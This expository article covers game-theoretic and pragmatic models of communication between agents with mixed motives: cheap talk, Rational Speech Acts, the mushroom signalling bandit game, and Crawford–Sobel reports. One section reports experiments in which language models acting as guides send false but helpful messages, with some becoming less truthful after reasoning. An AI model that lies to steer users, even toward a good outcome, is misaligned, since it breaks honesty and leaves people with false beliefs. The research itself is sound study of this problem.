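# Communication between agents with different goals: persuasion, deception, politeness, honest signalling and commitment

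## When speaker and listener want different things: the basic model

Economists, linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers all study communication between agents whose goals differ. In the simplest case, a speaker who knows something sends a message to a listener, who then acts. Both care about what the listener does, but they may value it differently. For example, a customer who knows little about computers might ask a salesperson which of two laptops to buy. The customer wants the one that fits their work. The salesperson may want that too, since satisfied customers come back, but earns a commission on only one of the laptops. They have mixed motives, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The salesperson has to choose what to say, knowing that the customer will decide how far to believe it.

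Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring example to isolate the effect of goals. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer, Rayco, thinks the two are equally likely and must give her a demanding or an undemanding job. Rayco gains 1 if a high-ability Sally gets the demanding job, 3 if a low-ability Sally gets the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Suppose Sally also gains only from a match, because the wrong job would bore or exhaust her. Then Rayco can ask her, and she has no reason to lie.

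Now suppose that the demanding job pays better, so that Sally prefers it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco still considers high and low ability equally likely, so it expects 1.5 from the undemanding job and 0.5 from the demanding one, and assigns her the undemanding job. If Sally's ability is in fact high, both get nothing, although her claim was true and both would have gained if Rayco had believed it.

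Economists call Sally's words cheap talk because saying them does not directly affect her payoff, they bind nobody, and Rayco cannot check them. They still have consequences, because Rayco acts on them. A misinformed Rayco makes a mistake, which also hurts Sally when their interests coincide. Farrell and Rabin's Sally tells the truth only when it benefits her, which it always does in the first version of the game.

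The standard tool for such analysis is equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only their own. Such a pattern of talk and response can persist once both sides expect it, and one game may have several. Even when Sally and Rayco want exactly the same thing, there is a "babbling" equilibrium in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says and she, knowing this, has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd for people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask themselves something like "Why would she want me to think that?"

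### From a state of the world to a reward

Answering that question requires a model of the speaker. The usual starting point is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) applies it to conversation. Only the speaker knows the state of the world, such as which laptop suits the customer. The speaker sends a message. The listener updates a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and then chooses an action. Finally, each agent receives a reward. The speaker and the listener each have their own reward function, which gives the value to that agent of each action the listener may take in each state.

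Franke and colleagues can then define cooperation exactly, as the case in which the two reward functions are the same. The opposite extreme is a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Informative talk is impossible in such a game, since the speaker has no reason to help an opponent and the listener has no reason to believe one. Enemies do threaten each other and are believed, but their interests overlap a little, because both prefer compliance to the outcome in which nobody gets what they want.

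### Grice's cooperative speaker and the Rational Speech Acts framework

The study of conversation first developed at the cooperative end of this range. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people who talk to each other observe a Cooperative Principle, by which each contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He grouped the principle's maxims into four categories. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say nothing that they believe false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). A listener who assumes that the speaker follows these maxims can infer more than the words literally mean.

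Grice's assumption requires only a common immediate aim, and the ultimate aims can conflict. For example, two people may mend a car together while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. Grice also thought that talk has purposes beyond exchanging information, and wanted his scheme to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others".

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework, which turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, explains it with a plate of four cookies. Alex may have eaten any number of them, from none to all four, and each number is equally likely. The speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of them.

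The calculation begins with a literal listener, who takes each message at its dictionary meaning without considering why the speaker chose it. "Some" is true if Alex ate one, two, three or four cookies, so this listener gives each number a probability of 25%. "All" is true only if Alex ate four. The literal listener ties the rest of the model to word meanings, and real listeners need not be this naive.

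The next part of the model is a speaker who chooses messages by their effect on the literal listener. If Alex ate all four, the listener assigns the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.25 after hearing "some". The speaker therefore prefers "all", but with some noise, which is usually modelled with the softmax rule. This rule multiplies each message's utility, here the log of the listener's probability of the truth, by the speaker's precision, takes the exponential, and divides by the total over all messages so that the probabilities add up to 1. At precision 0, the speaker picks each message with equal probability. As precision grows, the probability of picking the best message approaches 1. At precision 1, the speaker says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2.

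A pragmatic listener infers the state of the world from the speaker's choice of message. If Alex had eaten one, two or three cookies, the speaker would certainly have said "some", but if Alex had eaten all four, the speaker would have said it only one time in five. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener lowers the probability of all four from the literal listener's 25% to about 6%. This is the everyday inference from "some" to "not all", except that the listener finds "not all" more likely without becoming certain of it.

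*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) rewrites the speaker's rule as a product of truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

In this basic form, the speaker cares only about how accurate the listener's beliefs are, not how the listener will use them. To a friend about to step into a busy street, a remark about a passing cloud could be as informative as one about an oncoming car, though less useful. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) instead models a speaker who aims to increase the reward from the listener's actions. This speaker is still cooperative, because the reward goes to the listener.

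### What fails without cooperation

The pragmatic listener's inferences go wrong when the speaker is not cooperative. Franke and colleagues discuss an exchange in which someone is asked where they are going and answers "Out". The speaker obviously knows more, and a cooperative speaker would have said more. Every listener understands at once that the speaker does not want to tell, but a theory that assumes full cooperation has trouble explaining how.

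Misleading answers are more dangerous. In a 1998 deposition in Paula Jones's civil suit against Bill Clinton, a lawyer asked Clinton whether he had ever been alone with Monica Lewinsky in the Oval Office. Clinton replied that it seemed to him she had brought him things once or twice at weekends. Someone who takes this for a cooperative answer will conclude that there was nothing more to report. Listeners normally benefit from this kind of inference, but here it benefits the speaker. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead, but he built no theory of such cases. Systematic accounts of non-cooperative language remain comparatively few, according to *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025).

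Researchers disagree about how much of Grice's theory to abandon when speaker and listener have different goals. *Strategic conversation* proves a link between the alignment of the players' preferences and Gricean principles such as sincerity, which suggests that the principles are only as reliable as the alignment. *Indirect answers and cooperation* argues that linguistic cooperation is essential even where the participants' other preferences diverge. This view has some merit, since an evasive witness still relies on the court to understand English, and a liar needs words to keep their meanings. A model can respect both points by keeping the literal listener unchanged and changing only what the speaker wants.

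### The speaker's weight on the listener

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, make this change. They point out that standard RSA models assume pure cooperation while models of deception tend to assume pure conflict, and they join the two with a single number, λ, the speaker's weight on the listener. Each agent has its own reward function, and the speaker values an action by this mixture:

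λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Only the listener's reward counts when λ = 1, and only the speaker's counts when λ = 0. The utility of a message is the average of this mixture of the two rewards over the listener's actions, weighted by how likely the listener is to take each action after hearing the message. The speaker chooses among messages by the softmax rule.

Suppose laptop A is worth 3 to the customer and 0 to the salesperson, while laptop B is worth 1 to the customer and 2 to the salesperson. If the salesperson puts weight λ on the customer's payoff and 1 − λ on their own, they value a sale of A at 3λ and a sale of B at λ + 2(1 − λ), or 2 − λ. They prefer to sell A only if λ exceeds 1/2. Their choice depends on the commission as well as on how much they care about the customer. If the commission on B doubles from 2 to 4, the same salesperson steers the customer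 towards A only if λ exceeds 2/3.

The customer does not know these numbers. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, A suits the customer and the rewards are those just given. In the second, B suits the customer, so B is worth 3 to them and A is worth 1, while the commission is unchanged. The salesperson recommends one of the laptops, expects the customer to follow the advice, and chooses with precision λ = 1. A pragmatic customer who knows λ can then work out how much evidence each recommendation gives about which laptop suits them.

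| λ | Chance that the salesperson recommends A when A suits the customer | Customer's belief that A suits them, after hearing "A" | Customer's belief that B suits them, after hearing "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 81% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 86% | 77% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

At λ = 0 the customer learns nothing from the advice, because the salesperson pushes B equally hard in both situations. Sally's claim of high ability failed for the same reason. In the rows between the extremes, a recommendation of A, which earns the salesperson nothing, changes the customer's belief more than a recommendation of B. Jurors reason this way about witnesses. A defendant benefits from an acquittal whether guilty or not, as Oktar and colleagues observe, while an eyewitness usually has little at stake. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for adjusting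 belief in a message to the speaker's competence and motives. Outside a worked example, the listener must also infer λ, either from their relationship with the speaker or from learning that the speaker gets a referral bonus.

A speaker with a low λ can still be honest, because honesty depends on how far the speaker's and listener's rewards overlap as well as on λ. Farrell and Rabin's Sally, for example, has a λ of 0 but is perfectly truthful when the right job for Rayco is also the right job for her. The table does not show an equilibrium, because its salesperson addresses a customer who believes everything, and the actual customer does not. If the customer ignores all advice at λ = 0, the salesperson no longer gains anything by recommending B. Reasoning in RSA usually ends after a few such steps, whereas an equilibrium requires each side's strategy to be a best reply to what the other actually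 does.

### Ways of dealing with the conflict

The salesperson in the earlier example knows that A suits the customer but earns money only on B. There are familiar words for what such a speaker might do, and they describe different responses to the same problem.

In honest signalling, messages reliably match the truth because speakers would not benefit from misreporting. Shared interests can produce this, as can a sacrifice that only a truthful speaker is willing to make. Franke and colleagues add social pressure. People gain status by giving useful information, and listeners who get poor advice can ask someone else. For example, a shop with regular customers has more to lose from a bad recommendation than a station stall whose customers rarely return.

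In persuasion, the speaker chooses messages or evidence to move the listener towards an action the speaker prefers, whether or not the speaker says anything false. The salesperson might dwell on B's excellent screen and leave out its short battery life. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) expresses persuasion in RSA terms by slightly changing the speaker's utility. An informative speaker maximises the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state, and a persuasive speaker does the same for a chosen state, true or not.

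Deception is deliberately causing a false belief for the speaker's own ends, and a lie is a statement that the speaker believes false. The two often go together, but *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives examples of each without the other. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, and does not mention that she went out with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without lying. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade to mislead his interrogators, but the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man was. In the model, a lie is a mismatch between the message and what the speaker believes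 about the state, while deception depends on the belief that the message leaves in the listener. Most definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive. Some philosophers drop this condition so that lying includes the case of a student who denies cheating to a dean, knowing that the dean is already sure of it.

Politeness softens the truth for the sake of the listener's feelings or the relationship. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a separate, social maxim. Scontras and colleagues describe how to build politeness into the speaker's utility, with one weight on informing the listener and the remaining weight on how good the listener will feel about the resulting belief. A speaker with this utility may tell a friend that an ugly haircut is "an interesting look", or that it is beautiful. This weighting differs from λ because it trades accuracy against the pleasantness of a belief, whether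 or not the listener acts on that belief.

A speaker can also change the problem itself by making a commitment, which ties a later choice to an earlier statement or rule through force, penalties or the agent's own preferences. If the salesperson offers a refund on a laptop that disappoints, recommending the wrong one is no longer profitable, so the customer can believe the recommendation without knowing λ. A bare promise carries no such penalty, but it can still bind a salesperson who minds breaking their word. A model can represent this with a utility function over behaviour, which depends on what the agent does or says as well as on the outcome.

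## Two players who share a reward: the signalling bandit game

Sumers and colleagues devised the signalling bandit game in 2021. In this game, a speaker with λ = 1, who values only the listener's reward, can often help the listener more by saying something false than by telling the truth. These falsehoods can't come from a conflict of interest, so the game is a useful baseline for cases in which goals differ.

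The name combines Lewis's signalling games with "bandit" problems, in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as a row of slot machines. In a standard signalling game only one object has any value, so a speaker who wants the listener to know the truth sends the same messages as one who wants the listener to choose well. In a signalling bandit every object has some value, so these two speakers may send different messages.

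### One patch of mushrooms

The original game used coloured shapes, and later experiments replaced them with mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A mushroom's value is the sum of the two, so a spotted green one is worth 3. A tourist who knows none of these values must take one mushroom from a patch of three. The guide knows them all but can tell the tourist about only one feature, assigning it a whole number from −2 to +2. There are 30 possible messages, of which six are true.

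The tourist is a literal listener, who believes the message and treats every value from −2 to +2 as equally likely for features the guide didn't mention, so those features count as 0 on average. The tourist then chooses by the softmax rule with precision 3, usually but not always taking the mushroom that seems best.

Suppose the patch holds a solid green mushroom (worth 2), a striped green one (worth 1) and a spotted blue one (worth −1). If the guide truthfully says "Green is +2", the tourist expects 2 from each green mushroom and 0 from the blue one. The softmax weights are e⁶, e⁶ and 1, or about 403, 403 and 1, so the tourist takes each green mushroom about half the time and earns 1.50 on average. No true message does better. "Striped is −1" makes the tourist less likely to take the striped green mushroom, but leaves the blue one as likely a choice as the solid green one. If the guide instead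 falsely says "Solid is +2", the weights become 403, 1 and 1, and the tourist almost always takes the best mushroom.

| Message | True? | Takes solid green (2) | Takes striped green (1) | Takes spotted blue (−1) | Tourist's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is +2" | yes | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.50 |
| "Striped is −1" | yes | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0.51 |
| "Spotted is +1" | yes | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% | −0.77 |
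| "Solid is +2" | no | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.99 |
| "Spotted is +2" | no | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | −0.99 |

The guide tells the lie "Solid is +2" to help the tourist, whereas the true statement "Spotted is +1" leads the tourist to choose the worst mushroom in the patch nine times out of ten.

### Three aims for the speaker

The guide's choice of message depends on its objective. Sumers and colleagues compare three objectives, each of which assigns a utility to every message.

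The belief speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs, as in basic RSA:

U(message) = log P(true values of all features | message)

This speaker never sends a false message, because a false message gives the true values a probability of 0. Each of the six true messages gives the value of one feature and leaves the other five unknown, so all six are equally informative and the speaker picks among them at random. In the patch above, this earns the tourist 0.68 on average, hardly more than the 0.67 from picking a mushroom at random.

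The action speaker identifies the best object in advance and tries to get the listener to take it:

U(message) = log P(listener takes the best object | message)

The combined speaker cares about the value of whatever the listener takes, and so multiplies each object's value by the chance that the listener will take it, and adds up the results:

U(message) = Σ P(listener takes object | message) × value of object

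The last column of the table above shows this utility. Both the action speaker and the combined speaker prefer "Solid is +2" here. They differ when the message most likely to get the listener to choose the best object also leaves some risk of a very bad choice. In one such context, with a red circle as the best object and a blue square to avoid, the action speaker got the listener to take the circle 74% of the time, for an average reward of 0.456. The combined speaker did so only 63% of the time but averaged 0.482, because it warned the listener off the square more often.

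### What the simulated speakers said

Sumers and colleagues ran all three speakers on the 84 possible sets of three objects. They measured the reward in the context the speaker saw, and the average reward if the listener applied the same belief in every other context.

| Speaker | True messages | Listener takes the best object | Reward in the present context | Average reward over all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
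| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The combined speaker more than doubled the listener's reward in the present context, although almost two thirds of its messages were false. Some of these were mistakes caused by the noisy softmax rule the speaker used to choose messages. Choosing at random from the 30 messages would produce a true one only 20% of the time. But even when the researchers removed the noise, the speaker told the truth only 49% of the time, because exaggerating increased the listener's reward.

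The last column shows the downside. A listener who has learned that solid mushrooms are worth 2 will take a solid blue one from the next patch and lose 2. Averaged over all contexts, the combined speaker's messages were worth slightly less than randomly chosen true ones.

### Why a longer horizon favours the truth

In another simulation, the speakers addressed a listener who could choose among all nine objects. The combined speaker's share of true messages rose from 36% to 53%, and its average reward over three-object contexts rose from 0.522 to 0.949. Without noise, it always sent the true message "Green is +2" and earned 1.28 on average. The action speaker did worse even without noise, because its choice of message depended only on the green circle, the best of the nine objects. It sent "Green is +2" and the false "Circle is +2" equally often, so half its messages were true.

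Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, turned this into a continuous effect by giving the speaker a horizon, H, the number of choices that the listener will make after hearing the message. The speaker sees only the first patch and averages over the possibilities for the rest:

U(message) = (1/H) × reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unknown patch

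In the patch worked out above, the false message "Solid is +2" earns 1.99 now but nothing on average later, because solid mushrooms, like all the others, are worth 0 on average. The true message "Green is +2" earns 1.50 now and 1.28 in an average later patch. With H = 1, the false message earns more. With H = 2, the false message earns 1.00 per choice and the true one earns 1.39, so one further unknown patch is enough to make the guide honest.

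The guide can tailor a false message to one patch by knowing which mistakes the tourist could make there. The guide can't predict those mistakes for patches nobody has seen, so it helps the tourist to know the features that matter most, and the guide does best by reporting green's actual value. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, found the same shift in simulations, with exaggerated descriptions at short horizons and truthful ones at long horizons. They also found that a listener who assumes a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind, and so treats a quick tip as a general lesson, can do worse than one who takes the words literally.

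However, the speaker's complete honesty in the noiseless simulation depends partly on the choice of numbers, because green's true value is also the highest value the speaker can name. If the speaker could say "Green is +4", a noisy listener would take green objects a little more reliably, so exaggerating would slightly increase the reward at any horizon. A long horizon removes the incentive to mislead the listener about which features are good, but not every incentive to overstate how good they are.

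### Truthfulness and relevance in people

None of these speaker models assigns value to truth itself. The combined speaker is truthful only when truth produces better choices, and people may not be like this. They do approximate when it helps. When asked for the time, they often round to the nearest five minutes, but they give the exact time to someone setting a watch. Linguists have long argued over whether such habits show that speakers aim for relevance, with truth a by-product, or whether Grice was right to make truthfulness a separate maxim.

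Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, answered with a speaker who has both aims. Relevance is the combined speaker's utility from the earlier model, the average value of what the listener takes. Truthfulness is worth +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. The speaker maximises a weighted sum:

r × relevance + (1 − r) × truthfulness

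The papers write this weight as λ, but we use r to avoid confusing it with the speaker's weight on the listener. Both players want the same mushroom here, and r measures only how willing the speaker is to sacrifice truthfulness to get it. In the patch above, the false statement "Solid is +2" scores 0.49 higher in relevance than "Green is +2" but 2 lower in truthfulness, so a noiseless speaker chooses the lie only when r exceeds 0.80.

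The researchers used the mushroom game in two experiments. In the first, participants were free to choose any of the 30 messages. In the second, they saw one message at a time and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent, and the messages included false ones that would help the tourist and true ones that would not. In both experiments some participants had instructions that favoured truth, some had instructions that favoured relevance, and some had neither. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal version of the study in computer code, gives the values of r that best fitted the answers:

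| Instructions | Free choice of message | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Favouring relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Every value lies between 0 and 1, so neither truth nor relevance alone explains what people said. In the second experiment, people became gradually more willing to endorse a false message as it became more helpful, which would not happen if they followed a strict rule against lying. The difference between 0.55 and 0.75 is a reason not to treat r as a fixed trait. Someone with 30 messages to choose from can usually find one that is both true and useful, so their choice rarely shows which matters more to them. The second task made people choose between truth and usefulness, and those given neutral instructions leaned towards usefulness.

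The 2022 study had rather different results. Its guides could describe a feature, as before, or give an instruction such as "Take the spotted green mushroom". The 99 guides who passed screening each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches in total. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to those with more. The descriptions were almost always true. Sumers and colleagues report that guides regularly said "Spotted is +1" even when the false "Spotted is +2" would have earned the tourist more.

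The option of giving an instruction may partly explain this honesty. A guide who wants a tourist to take a particular mushroom can say so, without having to invent a value for its pattern. But people who chose to describe could also have given an instruction, and they still didn't exaggerate. Perhaps they didn't see that exaggerating would work, because they never learned which mushrooms the tourists had taken. They also earned a fixed sum, so honesty cost them nothing, whereas experiments on people's general reluctance to lie put the speaker's own money at stake.

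People's truthfulness also affects how a listener should interpret them. The study's pragmatic listener assumed that guides cared only about reward, so after hearing "Spotted is +1" it still assigned +2 a fairly high probability. On the 1,569 descriptions, it earned 0.07 less on average than a listener who took them literally. On the 1,203 instructions, it earned 0.42 more, because it could infer from "Take the spotted green mushroom" that spots and green are probably good.

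### Language models as guides

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models in the guide's role, all since surpassed by newer systems. When the models could choose any message, almost all of the messages from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were true, and about 90% were helpful. Weaker models scored lower on both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, improved both. It raised the share of true messages from 41% to 59% in Llama 2 and from 63% to 91% in Mixtral.

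When asked to reason in writing before answering, the trained version of Mixtral sent more helpful messages (83%, up from 72%) but fewer true ones (57%, down from 91%). Its fitted value of r rose from 0.50 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues found very strong evidence that r rose in four of the seven models. The Llama and Mixtral models' reasoning focused on guiding the tourist to a good mushroom and seems to have neglected honesty.

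The say-or-stay-silent task gives the closest comparison with people. These are the fitted values of r for the models when they reasoned first:

| Guide | Prompt favouring truth | Neutral prompt | Prompt favouring helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral, before feedback training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

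GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to the prompt much as people do, and Liu and colleagues call its response pattern human-like. But with a neutral prompt it almost never endorsed a falsehood, however useful, and it behaved like an uninstructed person only when told that truth did not matter and that it was allowed to lie. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced mushrooms with houses for sale.

The raw answers suggest that the untrained Mixtral scarcely distinguished good messages from bad ones, so its 1.00 may not reflect a total preference for helpfulness. Under a neutral prompt without reasoning, the untrained Llama 2 endorsed every message it saw, and 31% of those messages were true and 59% were helpful. The messages that the untrained Mixtral endorsed after reasoning had almost the same rates, at 31% true and 60% helpful.

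Later work casts doubt on the idea that reasoning generally makes models less honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash on dilemmas in which honesty has a drawback. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once and more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. The two results are compatible because the lies differ. A false statement about mushrooms helps the person who hears it, whereas accepting the praise helps the user but hurts the teammate. A model that reasons about everybody's interests could move towards the lie in the first case and away from it in the second. Better training of the newer models may also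 explain the difference. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) found that in games where the adviser's reward differs from the listener's, models state nearly the truth plus a constant exaggeration.

### The same patch with a commission

Changing only the guide's reward changes the best message. Suppose the guide earns a commission of 3 if the tourist takes the spotted blue mushroom and nothing otherwise. The patch is the same as before, the tourist still believes every message, and the guide has no separate preference for telling the truth. The guide weighs the tourist's reward by λ and the commission by 1 − λ.

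With λ = 1 the guide ignores the commission and says "Solid is +2", as before. With λ = 0 the best message is "Spotted is +2" or, equally, "Blue is +2". Either one makes the tourist take the blue mushroom 99.5% of the time, so the guide earns 2.99 and the tourist loses 0.99. The best message changes at a λ of about 1/2, because when the tourist moves from the solid green mushroom to the spotted blue one, the tourist loses 3 and the guide gains 3. Both guides lie by saying that a feature is worth +2, and they differ only in which feature they name.

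Requiring the guide to say only true things helps the tourist slightly when the guide is selfish and hurts the tourist when the guide is cooperative. The selfish guide switches to "Spotted is +1", which still leads the tourist to pick the blue mushroom 91% of the time, and the tourist's average loss shrinks only from 0.99 to 0.77. The cooperative guide can no longer say "Solid is +2" and switches to "Green is +2", which lowers the tourist's reward from 1.99 to 1.50. When λ is between about 0.5 and 0.6, the best true message is "Striped is −1". It steers the tourist away from the one mushroom that is worth little to either player, and the tourist is then equally likely to pick their own favourite or the guide's.

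A longer horizon does not make the selfish guide honest either. If the commission applies in every later patch, "Spotted is +2" and "Blue is +2" remain the best messages as long as the tourist keeps believing them. The cooperative guide switched to true messages because false beliefs would hurt the tourist later, but the selfish guide, with λ = 0, gives that harm no weight.

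## An adviser with a known bias: how much can free talk convey?

The tourist in the mushroom game believes every message, so a guide with a commission can steer the tourist to the worst mushroom in the patch. A listener who knew about the commission would be more careful. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a speaker can still convey when talk is free, the listener can't check what the speaker says, and the listener knows exactly how far their goals differ.

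Suppose an engineer knows what share of a reserve fund a repair needs. This share, x, lies between 0 and 1, and the director who controls the fund considers every value equally likely. The engineer makes a report, and the director then releases a share a of the fund. The director wants to release exactly what the repair needs, while the engineer always wants a little more, to be on the safe side. Their rewards are:

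Director: −(a − x)²

Engineer: −(a − x − b)²

The number b is the engineer's bias, and the director knows it. Because the distances are squared, a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The two have mixed motives. If the repair needs 0.5 and b is small, they disagree about a few per cent of the amount to release, but both would much rather see the director release 0.6 than 0.1.

The bias can also reflect how much the speaker cares about the listener's reward. Suppose the engineer's purely selfish ideal is x + B, and she gives weight λ to the director's reward and 1 − λ to her own. The weighted sum is highest at x + (1 − λ)B, so she acts as if her bias were (1 − λ)B. For example, if B is 0.2 and λ is 0.75, her bias is 0.05.

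### Why the director can believe only vague reports

Suppose b = 0.05 and a repair needs 0.40. If the director takes figures at face value, the engineer says 0.45. The director could subtract 0.05 from every figure, but an engineer who expects this says 0.50. If the director subtracts 0.10, she says 0.55. No discount works, because whenever the director can work out x exactly from the report, the engineer gains by sending the report she would send if x were 0.05 higher. So no equilibrium can have reports that reveal x exactly, however small the bias.

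Now suppose the engineer says only whether the repair is small, medium or large, and the director releases 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 in response. An engineer whose repair needs 0.05 would like 0.10. With only three words to choose from, the smallest exaggeration she can make is to call the repair medium, which would get her 0.30. That is much more than she wants, so she truthfully calls it small.

This works only if the boundaries between the reports are in the right places. Suppose that the boundary between two neighbouring intervals is at t, that the lower interval has length L and that the upper one has length M. The director knows only which interval contains x, and so releases its midpoint, which is t − L/2 for the lower interval and t + M/2 for the upper one. An engineer whose repair needs exactly t must find the two reports equally good. If she preferred the upper one, engineers with slightly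 smaller needs would prefer it too, and would misreport. She is indifferent when her ideal, t + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

t + b = t + (M − L)/4, so M = L + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

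With b = 1/20, this quantity is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The cut-points are 0.133 and 0.467, and the director releases 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733. An engineer at the first cut-point ideally wants 0.183. Reporting a small need gets her 0.117 less than that and reporting a medium need gets her 0.117 more, so she is indifferent between the two reports.

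Equilibria with fewer intervals exist too. The table compares all three with exact honesty, using the average squared distance between what the director releases and what each of them wants:

| Reports in use | Cut-points | Director releases | Director's average loss | Engineer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.20 or 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
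| Three | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Exact honesty (not an equilibrium) | – | x | 0 | 0.0025 |

Three vague words remove about four fifths of the loss the director would suffer without advice. The last row shows that her own bias hurts the engineer too. If she could commit to reporting x exactly before inspecting the repair, her average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. But the director knows that she would rather exaggerate once she knows x.

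The reports are vaguest about large needs, because the engineer is always tempted to exaggerate upwards. "Large" covers more than half the range.

### How much bias it takes to end communication

Three intervals require a bias below 1/12, and two require a bias below 1/4. With b = 1/8, for example, the engineer can say only whether the repair needs more or less than a quarter of the fund. As b approaches 1/4, the lower interval shrinks towards zero. At b = 1/4, even an engineer whose repair needs no money would like 0.25, which is as close to 0.5 as to 0. An engineer with any greater need prefers 0.5, so nobody would make the lower report. The director learns nothing and releases 0.5.

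In Crawford and Sobel's model, only uninformative talk survives when incentives diverge widely, but small divergences leave room for a good deal of useful talk. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) omits this distinction when it summarises the classical theory as predicting that only uninformative talk survives when incentives diverge. Crawford and Sobel's central result, that every equilibrium divides the range into a finite number of intervals, extends well beyond this example to a wide class of rewards and probabilities in which the speaker always wants a higher action than the listener does. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

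### Babbling and the choice among equilibria

The first row of the table is a babbling equilibrium, like the one in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. Every cheap-talk game has one, whatever the players' goals.

Game theorists often rule out implausible equilibria by asking what a listener should conclude from a message that no one was expected to send. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why this fails for cheap talk. A babbling speaker may choose at random among all the available messages, so none is unexpected. "Small" and "large" could also swap meanings in the model, because a message's meaning depends only on how it is used.

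Both problems become more manageable if the players share a language. Economists have sometimes assumed that talk leads to efficient outcomes and sometimes that nobody believes it because it is free. Farrell and Rabin reject both assumptions. Joseph Farrell had already proposed a test for believing an unexpected claim: the listener accepts it if the speakers who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. Sally, the job applicant, wants the demanding job only if her ability is high. If Rayco has been ignoring what she says and giving her the undemanding job, only a high-ability Sally gains from being believed when she says "My ability is high", so the claim passes the test and babbling breaks down. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the claim fails the test.

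The same test is too strict when applied to the engineer. Suppose that in the three-report equilibrium she unexpectedly says "The repair needs more than 0.756". If the director believes this and releases the midpoint, 0.878, she gains exactly when her claim is true, so the director should believe her. But if engineers with the greatest needs regularly said this, "large" would come to mean a need between 0.467 and 0.756, and the director would release only 0.61 in response. An engineer who needed 0.75 would then claim to need more than 0.756. As Blume and colleagues note, Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium of a Crawford–Sobel game in which communication is possible.

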